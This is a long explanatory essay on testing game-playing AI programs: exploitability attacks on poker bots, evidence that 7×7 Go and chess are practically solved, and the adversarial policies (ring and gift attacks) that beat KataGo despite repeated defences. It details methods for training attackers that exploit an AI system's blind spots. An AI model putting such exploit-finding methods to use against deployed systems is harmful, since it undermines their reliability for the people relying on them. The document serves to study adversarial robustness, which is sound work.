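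Rock-paper-scissors shows the same effect in an extreme form. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper, but breaks even on average against one who plays perfectly by choosing at random. A perfect strategy protects its user against every opponent, but it is not designed to find a particular opponent's weaknesses. Playing against Cepheus is therefore a rather poor test of a program's exploitability, even though Cepheus is a very strong opponent.

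These small losses were hard to measure. Each program played Cepheus in a million pairs of games. Both games in a pair used the same cards, with the positions reversed, to cancel out some of the luck. An ordinary match of 100,000 games would have had an error margin of 31 mbb/g, which is more than any program in the table lost.

People did worse than the programs. After the 2015 announcement, anyone could play Cepheus online. Bowling and colleagues ranked the players who had at least 500 games by their results in half of those games, then measured their losses in the other half, so that luck in the ranking would not affect the result. The best fifth lost 87 mbb/g.

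### Overfitting to a simplified game

Most programs before Cepheus solved a simplified game, because the full one was too large. Their designers grouped similar hands and had the program play every hand in a group the same way. They then ran an algorithm such as CFR on the smaller game and used the resulting strategy in real poker.

Johanson and colleagues followed two such strategies during training. In the simplified game, exploitability kept falling, as the theory predicts. In the real game, it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily, which measurements in the simplified game alone would not have shown. The extra training was adapting each strategy to features of the simplified game that real poker does not share, a problem machine-learning researchers call overfitting.

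In limit hold'em, each of the methods that Johanson and colleagues tested produced less exploitable strategies as the simplified game became more detailed, although earlier work on toy poker games had found cases where adding detail made the resulting strategy far more exploitable. Training with slightly wrong payoffs could also help. When they trained a program with a 4 per cent bonus added to winners' payoffs, its exploitability in the real game fell from 267 to 261 mbb/g. They suggest that the false payoffs may have masked some of the errors caused by grouping hands.

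CFR-BR, the last program in the table above, used the same simplified game as Hyperborean 2011, but its designers looked for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the real game. That cut exploitability from 106 to 37 mbb/g. The two programs' losses to Cepheus were 8.0 and 9.2, a difference well within the margin of error, so matches against Cepheus would not have revealed the improvement.

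### Attacking a game that is too large to search

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of the chips they have left. The competition version has more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^14 in limit hold'em, and nobody can compute a full best response. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, an attack that requires less computation.

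The attacking program knows the strategy it is facing. After each of the opponent's actions, it updates the probability of every hand the opponent might hold. It then looks only one action ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again after that. Let P be the chips in the pot, c the cost of calling and w the chance of winning if play continues without further bets. Calling is then worth

wP − (1 − w)c.

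To value a raise of a chips, the program also works out f, the chance that the opponent folds immediately, and w′, the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The raise is worth

fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)].

The attacker takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

In the 2016 competition, the top three no-limit programs finished within 24 mbb/g of one another in all their matches. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner, but they tested the other two, Slumbot and Act1, and two older versions of Hyperborean. They found with 97.5 per cent confidence that the right opponent could beat each of the four by more than 3,180 mbb/g, at least four times what it would lose by folding every hand.

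An attack like this gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The attacker is one legal opponent, so its average winnings can't exceed those of the best response. In the notation used earlier, for any opponent τ,

v − u(σ, τ) ≤ exploitability(σ).

A successful attack on a poker program shows that its worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss the attack caused. If an attack fails, the worst-case loss could still be large, because another opponent might do better. An upper bound has to cover every possible opponent, as the calculation for Cepheus did.

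How much the attack wins depends heavily on its setup. With 56 bet sizes available in every round, it won 763 mbb/g from Slumbot. When Lisý and Bowling allowed it only to check or call in the first two rounds, it won 3,763 mbb/g against the same Slumbot strategy. Without that restriction, it tended to make large bets too early, before it had learned much about Slumbot's cards. With the restriction and only two bet sizes, it won 4,020 mbb/g.

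Another program, built by Lisý and Bowling, did not group hands but was prepared for only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all of a player's chips. When the attacker used only those two sizes, it lost 536 mbb/g. A full best response limited to the same bets won 90 mbb/g, so the attack had missed a weakness, and someone who ran only the attack might have concluded that the program was very hard to exploit. When Lisý and Bowling then allowed the attacker 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/g by exploiting the way the program treated each unfamiliar bet as one it was prepared for.

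Even the exactly calculated figure of 90 was only a lower bound for the real game, because it left out every opponent who used another bet size. Lower bounds are also unreliable for ranking programs. The best attack on Act1 won 3,302 mbb/g, less than the best attack on Slumbot. Act1 may well be stronger in the worst case, or the attack may have missed one of its weaknesses.

### Attackers that learn

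Local best response relies on assumptions chosen for poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with learning. Once the strategy under test is fixed, finding a best response becomes a single-player problem, which a program can learn to solve by trial and error. The paper's program, ISMCTS-BR, combines a neural network with a search that samples the opponent's possible hands according to their exact probabilities.

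The researchers first tested the method in games where they already knew how much a perfect attacker would win. Against random play in several small games, it won at least 95 per cent of that amount. In limit hold'em it won 90 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for local best response. They also used it outside poker, against Go programs.

The learned attacker did not always win more than the simpler one, local best response. It won 1,259 mbb/g against a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot. Local best response had won more than three times as much from the original after Lisý and Bowling adjusted it by hand. Without their restriction on the early rounds, local best response had won at most 763 mbb/g, less than the learned attacker. A tester with only the learned attacker's result would have greatly underestimated the worst-case loss.

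Researchers still compute exploitability exactly when the game is small enough. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) complain that the field otherwise relies on tiny games or on matches between programs. They object that tiny games pose a different kind of problem from large ones, and that match results are hard to interpret because A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. They released software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of decision points. One of the games is a version of 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's stones.

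Rudolph and colleagues used these programs to compare training methods over 7,000 runs. None of the specialised methods they tested outperformed simpler, general-purpose ones, although many researchers had assumed that games with hidden information needed specialised methods. They also observe that in complex games, players with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice. However, a program that wins reliably does not necessarily have low exploitability, as Hyperborean 2009 shows.

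Exact calculation is still feasible only for games that are small compared with the ones people play. For a closely related form of hidden Hex, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 3×3 was the largest board feasible within a reasonable computing budget. Researchers who train a program on a substitute for the real game can avoid the overfitting problem by measuring exploitability in the real game. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) does this for strategies that group poker hands, and *NashDreamer* (2026) does it for a program that learns its own model of the game.

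For larger games, researchers usually train a new attacker instead. *NashPG* (2025) describes training one against each fixed strategy and also playing 1,024-game matches between the finished programs. In limit hold'em, a match of that length would have an error margin of about 300 mbb/g.

*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) reports both kinds of evidence for a no-limit hold'em program trained for four days by self-play. In 900,000 hands it was about level with a recent version of Slumbot, winning 13.5 mbb/g with an error margin of 36.7. Local best response lost to it by about 1,623 mbb/g. This is encouraging because the same kind of attack had won thousands from the 2016 programs. But exploitability cannot be negative, so an attack that loses gives no useful lower bound. The program that had prepared for only two bet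 sizes also beat one form of this attack, then lost heavily to another.

The same problem arose in one of Kubíček and colleagues' smaller games, where estimates made with a trained attacker put the exploitability of some strategies below zero. They explain that their method gives only a lower bound. In those cases, the attacker had failed to find even a break-even response.

### Opponents who do not know the strategy

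A best response requires full knowledge of a strategy, which real opponents rarely have. Johanson and colleagues wrote that the least exploitable program they had found could lose 135 mbb/g, but that an opponent who did not know its complete strategy in advance was unlikely to win that much.

Exploitable programs could do well for years because the best response to them is hard to find. Someone who already had the best response to one such program would need only about 3,700 games to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead, which is 18 hours at the pace Bowling and colleagues assumed. Exploitability measures how much an opponent could win, but not how long it would take to learn how. Timbers and colleagues trained their attacker against two strategies for a small poker game, one that folded every hand and one that came from a few passes of CFR+. The two had almost exactly the same exploitability,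 but the second was harder for the attacker to exploit.

How far this protects a program depends on what its opponents can find out. They might obtain a copy of it. Timbers and colleagues note that an attacker who can see only a program's actions can still estimate its probabilities by querying it repeatedly or training an imitation. Seeing only the actions makes the attack weaker but does not prevent it. They also allow that when adversaries have little access to a program, its results in ordinary matches may deserve more weight. Anyone who relies on limited access needs evidence about the opponents as well as the program. Cepheus's protection does not depend on limited access, and visitors to its website could inspect its strategy as well as play against it.

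## Games that are solved in practice but not proved

No existing computer could prove the value of Go on a 7×7 board, but people may already know how to play it perfectly. David Wu used KataGo, the Go program he created, to build large collections of analysed openings, which he publishes on its opening-book website. He suspects that most of the preferred lines for 7×7 are perfect. A game like this is practically solved, meaning that there is strong evidence of perfect or nearly perfect play but no proof or calculated limit on the error. Chess is a weaker case because, although nearly all experts think it is a draw, nobody has a comparable guide to playing it.

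In Go, White receives extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. With the right komi, perfect play ends in a tie, so that komi equals the game's value in points. This value depends slightly on the rules. Chinese rules count a player's stones and the territory they surround, while Japanese rules count territory and captured stones. If Black makes the last move, Black usually scores one point more under Chinese rules than under Japanese rules.

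### How the opening books grew

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are most promising and how likely each player is to win. The search plays out the promising moves and applies the network to the resulting positions. This saves a lot of computation, but the search may barely examine a strong move that the network rates poorly.

The book-building method forces the search to look at such moves. Starting from the empty board, KataGo added moves to the book over many thousands of rounds. In each round, it chose up to 64 positions already in the book and searched each one for the best move not yet in the book, treating the moves already there as illegal. It added the new move, banned that one too, and ran a shorter search to estimate the value of the remaining moves. For 7×7, the two searches took about 15,000 and 7,500 steps. Once the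 book held the three most natural moves in a position, the next search there spent all its effort finding a fourth.

The program mostly chose positions that good play was likely to reach, but Wu also steered it by hand. He made it search much more deeply into lines that earlier analysts had published as perfect, and into bad moves that were hard to refute. He built separate books for Japanese and Chinese-style rules, and several times expanded each to cover every position in the other. The right komi differs by one point between the two rule sets, so this directed a lot of analysis at one-point differences.

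### The evidence for 7×7

As the 7×7 books grew to five, ten and then fifty times their earlier size, the verdicts on the main lines through the first five to seven moves hardly changed. The mistakes that the larger books corrected were either in lines that arise only after someone has played badly, or deep in a main line where another move worked just as well. As far as Wu knows, none of the deeper analysis he forced by hand showed that a rejected move was better than the preferred one.

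KataGo's estimates for the empty 7×7 board are also unusually sharp. If the value of a game is exactly 8, perfect play gives Black a certain win with a komi of 7.5, a tie with 8 and a certain loss with 8.5. Wu, writing as lightvector, published estimates from ordinary searches, not from the books, in *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*. They are close to this pattern on 7×7 and get further from it as the board grows.

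| Board | Fairest komi (Japanese rules) | Black's chances with half a point less | At the fairest komi | With half a point more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 8 | 99% | 50% | 3% |
| 8×8 | 9 | 84% | 50% | 2% |
| 9×9 | 6 | 70% | 48% | 26% |
| 19×19 | 6.5 | 52% | 49% | 45% |

KataGo's figures for 8×8 make it nearly certain that the right komi is no higher than 9, but less certain that it is no lower. Wu explains that White has some risky tactics that probably fail. If they work, the right komi could be several points lower.

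Wu writes that the books do "NOT" solve 7×7 in a rigorous sense, because they leave out nearly all possible lines and almost certainly contain several mistakes. But he thinks a program that followed the book to its end and then finished the game with a powerful search might not be far from "literally unbeatable". In an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he adds that even 6×6 has no rigorous proof. In 2009, van der Werf and Winands expected programs like theirs to solve 6×6 within five years.

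### When more search changes the answer, and when it does not

The same method gave less stable results on larger boards. As the 8×8 books grew, the verdicts changed on several of the hundreds of important variations in the first five to ten moves. One move that had seemed to lose turned out to be as good as any other, and one line that still looked like a draw after millions of search steps was in fact lost. The 9×9 books are less certain still. In February 2026 Wu made them about 70 per cent larger, and the new analysis changed the verdicts on various lines several moves into the game from draws to wins or losses, or the other way round.

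These reversals show that the method can expose a wrong verdict, which makes its failure to overturn the 7×7 result much stronger evidence that the result is correct.

A result can also stay the same because the search has not yet gone deep enough. On the 3×7 board, van der Werf and Winands's solver found at a depth of 23 moves that Black could win by 5 points. The result did not change until depth 39, when Black's winning margin rose to 21 points, the whole board. A search stopped at depth 38 would have given a stable result that was wrong by 16 points.

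More search may not help either if the network misjudges the positions the search reaches. Before Wu built the current 9×9 books, an earlier attempt ran for hundreds of millions of steps without refuting one of Black's opening moves, on the 3-4 point near a corner. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* describes the line by which Black seemed to survive, in which nearly every move was forced. After Wu trained the network specifically for 9×9 for about three months, it suggested a new reply for White that probably wins, although Wu is far from confident about that verdict too.

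Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Go collection from the early 1700s, shows how badly a network can misjudge an unusual position. It has a huge chain of stones that the opponent could capture at once but must leave alone until the right moment. This situation is so rare in normal games that Wu calls an ordinary Go program "basically hopeless" at the problem. He trained KataGo on this single position for a week, and enthusiasts continued the training for months. Their analysis changed both the accepted winner and the margin.

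The stability of the 7×7 books is therefore good evidence that KataGo has not simply overlooked a better move. It is weaker evidence that there is no deep tactic the network misjudges every time it comes up. Adversaries have exploited such a blind spot to beat KataGo on the full-size board. Comparing the Japanese and Chinese books would not help much, because both came from KataGo. A strong program with a different design would be a better check.

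### Thirty years at nine points

One of the most settled conclusions about 7×7 Go now looks wrong. Strong players, including some professionals, claimed to have solved the board as early as 1989. Huang (2015), in *7x7 Go is weakly solved*, reported a new claim by the Chinese professional Li Zhe that the right komi under Japanese rules is 9. In the discussion, van der Werf replied that this matched the older human solutions, which he said had never been strict proofs, and asked whether Li had written a program to calculate it. Another participant, relying on a machine translation of Li's article, said that Li had combined human and computer analysis, and that the result could not be proved but "the likelihood is ~100%".

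In 2020, people working with KataGo found a move for White that the published solutions had missed. White offers a stone for capture. If Black captures it, another White move becomes a serious threat that Black has to answer. If Black resists instead, a very complicated fight follows. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) explains that this sacrifice makes an earlier, quiet connecting move playable, though most analysts had rejected it. With the sacrifice available, White appears to hold Black to a win by 8 under Japanese rules.

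Under Chinese rules the new line gives Black 9 points, the same as the old lines, so the accepted value still holds. This may help explain why analysts missed the move for so long. An analyst counting by Chinese rules would have seen no advantage in it unless they also tracked who made the last move.

In 2011, *Towards a solution of 7x7 Go with Meta-MCTS*, by Chou and colleagues, described a program that built a large 7×7 opening book. According to Wu, the program found the crucial moves nine years before KataGo did. But it played imperfectly after those moves, and Chou and colleagues did not publish who would move last, so nobody noticed that the Japanese value might be 8. The program also won all twenty of its 7×7 games against professionals, although in one of them the professional might have won by playing without mistakes.

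Human analysts also lost some of their earlier knowledge. A slightly odd move that the KataGo books recommend appears in solutions from before 1990 but not in some later ones. Wu is cautious about the new value as well, and asks whether 7×7 might have "any secrets left".

Mistakes on smaller boards could be far larger than one point. Van der Werf and Winands compared their computed values with solutions published by Ted Drange and others, then worked through the differences with Drange by email until they found the human errors. On 3×7, the analysts had not looked far enough ahead. On 4×6, they missed Black's best fifth move and gave the win as 1 point instead of 8. Drange expected Black to win by 4 on 4×7, but a very similar move there lets Black capture everything. For 5×6, one source gave a tie and Drange gave a 2-point win for Black, but the proven result is a 4-point win.

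### The case that chess is a draw

In 1889 Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world chess champion, wrote that all experts now accepted that a properly played game should end in a draw. The games of his time gave this view little support. *Lengthy Correspondence* (The Spectator, 2022) reports that 75 per cent of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches, under 25 per cent of the slow games did. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (DeepMind, 2020) still described the draw only as "widely hypothesised".

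Some of the best evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers. The 33rd world championship final ended in August 2025 after nearly three years. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of the 136 games were draws. The other ten were wins only because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, had died. The ten opponents who received those wins shared the title. In the 34th final, about 57 games, or 54 per cent, had finished by late August 2026, and all were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The winner of the 32nd final had already described, in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, how very difficult it had become to win at this level.

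Programs draw most of their games against each other too. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) gives draw rates of around 65 to 75 per cent for elite human players and 95 per cent for top engines. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Jouni played two versions of the engine Stockfish against each other in 100-game matches without prepared openings. With a minute each and a little extra time per move, they drew 98 per cent. With twice as much time, they drew every game, and Jouni declared chess solved. Another forum member replied that such a match proves nothing by itself, but that together with the long rise in engine strength it amounts to an "ultraweak solution". By Allis's standard it does not, because nobody has proved the value of chess as Nash's argument does for Hex.

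The draw rate depends on how the games begin. *Season 28 premier division statistics* (2025) records draws in only 59.4 per cent of games in a top engine league. But the organisers chose the openings and left the engines almost no freedom to vary them. Organisers often pick unbalanced openings because engines would otherwise draw nearly every game, so this lower figure is weak evidence about the normal starting position.

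If White had a forced win, stronger players would probably find it more often, or at least enough of it to win more games. Instead, the share of draws has risen as play has improved, which is better evidence that the game is a draw than the result of any single tournament.

The games are not independent tests, though. Jouni's two players were versions of the same program, and correspondence players tend to consult similar engines. If they all overlook the same winning idea for White, it never gets played. A win as well hidden as Black's 21-point win on the 3×7 Go board would leave a long record of draws. Engines can misjudge positions even in much smaller games than chess. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* reports 5×5 chess positions that Stockfish evaluated incorrectly. Caution also adds to the number of draws among human players, who often prefer a safe half point to a risky attempt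 to win.

The claim that chess is a draw is less precise than the claim about 7×7 Go. An error of one point makes a Go value wrong, but analysts could misjudge White's advantage in chess by quite a lot and the game would still be a draw if the true advantage were too small to win. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman thinks Black could waste a whole move early on and probably still draw. It would be very surprising if chess turned out to be a win for White, but the evidence is of the same kind that supported the 9-point value for 7×7 Go.

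### How far the endgame tables reach

Researchers have also been working out exact results starting from the end of the game. Tables now hold the result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Lichess' *Op1* describes an extension to eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. The work was manageable because neither pawn can promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position already in the tables. The new tables hold about 5 × 10^14 positions, only 1.3 per cent of those with eight pieces, but they cover about half of the eight-piece endings that come up in real games.

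Lichess sees no prospect of a complete set of eight-piece tables soon. In May 2026 syzygy, who also wrote the standard seven-piece tables, released a program that could in principle produce the full set on ordinary hardware (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). He expected the set to need 1.5 to 2 petabytes of storage and did not expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030. One of the program's first tables matched statistics that Marc Bourzutschky, who built the tables for Lichess, had calculated separately.

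Even a complete set of tables would cover only chess positions with far fewer pieces than the 32 at the start. Captures are mandatory in checkers, so games quickly reached positions in the ten-piece tables, but chess players can usually decline to capture.

The tables have settled some old arguments. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov reached one of the most famous endings in chess in the ninth game of their 1984 world championship match. Analysts took about thirty years to show convincingly that Black's only drawing move was a bishop retreat to the corner, and the new tables confirm it. In a 2000 game between Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky, Black had the bishop that normally secures a draw in such endings, but the tables show that White could have won.

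The best-known reversal is the chess ending of two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which the knight and its king seemed able to hold out near a corner, and for more than a century most authorities considered the ending a draw. Ken Thompson's computer tables showed in 1983 that the bishops generally win, because they can eventually drive the defender out. The longest wins take 66 moves, so some would be draws in a tournament, where a player can normally claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

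### What happened to the experts' verdicts

| Question | Experts' verdict | Later result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×7 Go | Black wins by 5 | Black wins by 21 | proof |
| 4×6 Go | Black wins by 1 | Black wins by 8 | proof |
| 4×7 Go | Black wins by 4 | Black wins by 28 under basic ko | proof |
| 5×6 Go | tie, or Black wins by 2 | Black wins by 4 | proof |
| 7×7 Go, Japanese rules | Black wins by 9 | probably by 8 | deeper search |
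| 7×7 Go, Chinese rules | Black wins by 9 | unchanged so far | deeper search |
| *Igo Hatsuyōron* problem 120 | disputed for centuries | different winner and margin from the recent consensus | deeper search |
| Two bishops against a knight | draw | generally a win | endgame tables |
| Karpov–Kasparov, 1984 | one drawing move | confirmed | endgame tables |
| Leko–Beliavsky, 2000 | this type of ending is normally a draw | White could have won | endgame tables |
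| Checkers | draw | confirmed | proof |
| Othello | draw | confirmed | proof |
| Chess | draw | open | – |

On the 3×7, 4×6 and 4×7 boards, the experts named the right winner but were far off on the score. Expert verdicts that the full games of checkers and Othello are draws have held up. This mildly supports the view that chess is a draw, although experts long judged the endgame of two bishops against a knight to be a draw too, and they were wrong.

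We cannot use the table to estimate how often experts are wrong, because its cases are not a random sample. Researchers tend to write up surprises, and van der Werf and Winands discuss their four boards in a section headed "Surprising results". They say much less about the boards on which human analysts were right. Lichess likewise chose positions that would show what its tables could do. Some of the errors are related, since analysts missed nearly the same move on 4×6 and 4×7. Computers could prove only the smaller problems, so the proved cases may be a poor guide to how reliable experts are on a game as large as chess.

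## How superhuman Go programs were beaten

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat the Go program KataGo with a strategy learned from a program that loses to beginners. By 2022, before his win, hardly anyone expected a human to beat the best Go programs again. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates superhuman play to another AlphaGo victory, in May 2017. A later program, ELF OpenGo, won all twenty of its games against four leading professionals, and KataGo became even stronger. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) quotes Lee calling such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated".

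People also had a theoretical reason for confidence, which *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes. KataGo learns by self-play, playing millions of games against itself and adjusting its network to fit the results. Mathematicians have proved that some idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Self-play can go round in circles in games like rock-paper-scissors, but some researchers had argued that such loops become rarer in games like Go as the players improve.

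Neither the record nor the theory ruled out a serious weakness. The professionals were trying to play good Go, so their games showed little about how a program would handle an opponent who plays badly on purpose to reach strange positions. The theorems describe idealised procedures, but KataGo's training was finite. Its network learned mostly from positions that come up when KataGo plays itself, so it gets almost no practice in judging shapes that neither side builds in those games.

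### Training an opponent for one program

Wang and colleagues trained new programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. An adversary could place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and play, it could also run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the numbers inside the network, an arrangement called "gray-box" access. KataGo itself stayed the same throughout, so it could not learn from its losses.

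The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, because a random player would lose every game to the strongest version. They moved on to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough, and then let KataGo search gradually further ahead.

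The researchers wanted an adversary that beat KataGo but lost to people KataGo would easily beat, since that would point to a specific weakness in KataGo rather than to a better Go player. Both of their main adversaries beat KataGo but lost to a team member who was a Go novice. The stronger of the two played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about a novice's level.

The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass in succession. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed, the adversary passed, and the scattered stones prevented KataGo's areas from counting as territory. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

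Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) reports that some Go players dismissed the first draft because it seemed to rely on a quirk of the rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under those rules, and that they had configured it to use them and switched off its optional features for human-style scoring. So KataGo lost the game it was set up to play. But the critics were right that the weakness was narrow, and it disappeared once KataGo ran even 32 steps of search before each move.

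The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while anything was left to decide. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified program. They trained a second adversary the same way against this version, and it won by capturing stones, a completely different strategy. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

In some local stalemates the right move is to pass, but the ban on passing forced the modified KataGo to play on and lose stones. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the second adversary against ordinary KataGo, to make sure that it was not just exploiting the ban.

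| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used 600 steps per move throughout. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at about 128 steps per move, and that 10 million steps take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

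### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The second adversary starts by building a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it. For most of this time KataGo could easily save the ring, often by capturing the group inside it. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for only a few months might find the right move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until just before the capture.

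David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested an explanation in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from the points around it. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can keep circulating and count the same liberties several times, which makes the group look safer than it is. Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training would have done little to correct the error. He was more than 70 per cent confident that this explanation was roughly right. In many test positions, KataGo's misjudgment disappeared when he broke the ring and left the rest of the fight much as it was.

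Deeper search helped KataGo but did not fully protect it. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 steps of search, it found a winning move in eight of them. The fully trained adversary had practised against deeper search, and the average gap between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. The researchers also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million steps per move. Even with a billion steps, it chose a losing move in all five.

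Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These are low win rates, but a novice would normally win none. Human players have since used the ring attack against several other programs, including China's FineArt.

Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program run by someone else, the strongest on its server at the time. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 steps per move.

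The attack needs room to form a ring of stones, and the adversary won only on boards of 12×12 or larger. Its success therefore does not directly undermine KataGo's analysis of 7×7 Go. But only 1% of the adversary's training games were on 7×7 boards, so its failure there is weak evidence that KataGo has no blind spots on small boards.

### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness and trained new adversaries against each defended program.

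In December 2022, Wu began the first defence by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play training games from hand-made positions in which a ring attack was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 steps, still by capturing rings.

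Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network with two adversaries. One used another version of the ring, and the other used a new method, which they call the gift attack. It leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a place where KataGo then needs to capture one stone back. Superko forbids the recapture, so the adversary keeps a group that should have died. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under superko and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

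Wu added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 steps had dropped from 65 per cent to 3, and the gift adversary's at 512 steps had dropped from 91 per cent to zero. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which builds a larger ring, and it won 75 per cent of its games at 4,096 steps.

The second defence took nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. Using 256 steps, KataGo learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against each adversary it had trained on. It became slightly weaker at ordinary Go but was still far stronger than any human.

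They then trained a final adversary, which the defended program had never met. They report in their summary that this adversary wins 90 per cent of its games after using 26 per cent as much computation as the program. The 90 per cent figure must come from games in which the program searched fairly lightly, because the adversary's win rate was 59 per cent when the program used 4,096 search steps and 42 per cent when it used 65,536.

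The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. If Wu's explanation was complete, this might have fixed the problem, though Wu had said it could go either way. The new program won two of three games against professionals and was about as strong as the best humans. An adversary retrained to attack it won 78 per cent of its games at 65,536 steps. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent at 512 steps.

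| Defended program | New adversary | Computation, as a share of the program's | 512 steps | 4,096 steps | 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | ring, last in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
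| Nine rounds | ring, trained separately | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine rounds | ring, trained separately | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Transformer | ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The last three columns give the adversary's win rate when the defended program uses that many search steps. The computation figure includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The transformer's figure is so high because the program took little computation to train and most of its adversary's training came from the attack on KataGo.

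The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. The other half of Wu's explanation, that large rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them properly, fits both kinds of program. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself gains little from exploring unusual shapes.

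Each of KataGo's patches worked against the attack it was designed for, then failed when someone searched for weaknesses again. To a human, the ring attacks are very similar, and anyone who can stop one can probably stop the rest. The networks learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. A test that only replayed old attacks would have measured how well a program had learned to stop those attacks, and the nine-round program would have done very well on it.

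As with the poker programs, a failed attack proved little. The two separately trained adversaries won only 4 and 5 per cent of their games against the nine-round program at 4,096 steps, but the last adversary in the series won 59 per cent. Knowing when to give up on an attack is also hard. The original adversary made little progress for the equivalent of several hundred days on one graphics processor, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

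Training KataGo to resist known attacks took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, if researchers can find ways to generate attacks with less computation. Wang and colleagues had also suggested that enough training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical. There was little sign of that by May 2024. The attack on that month's network needed 293 processor-days of extra training, compared with 1,098 for the ring attack on the December 2023 network, though Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to how the training happened to go.

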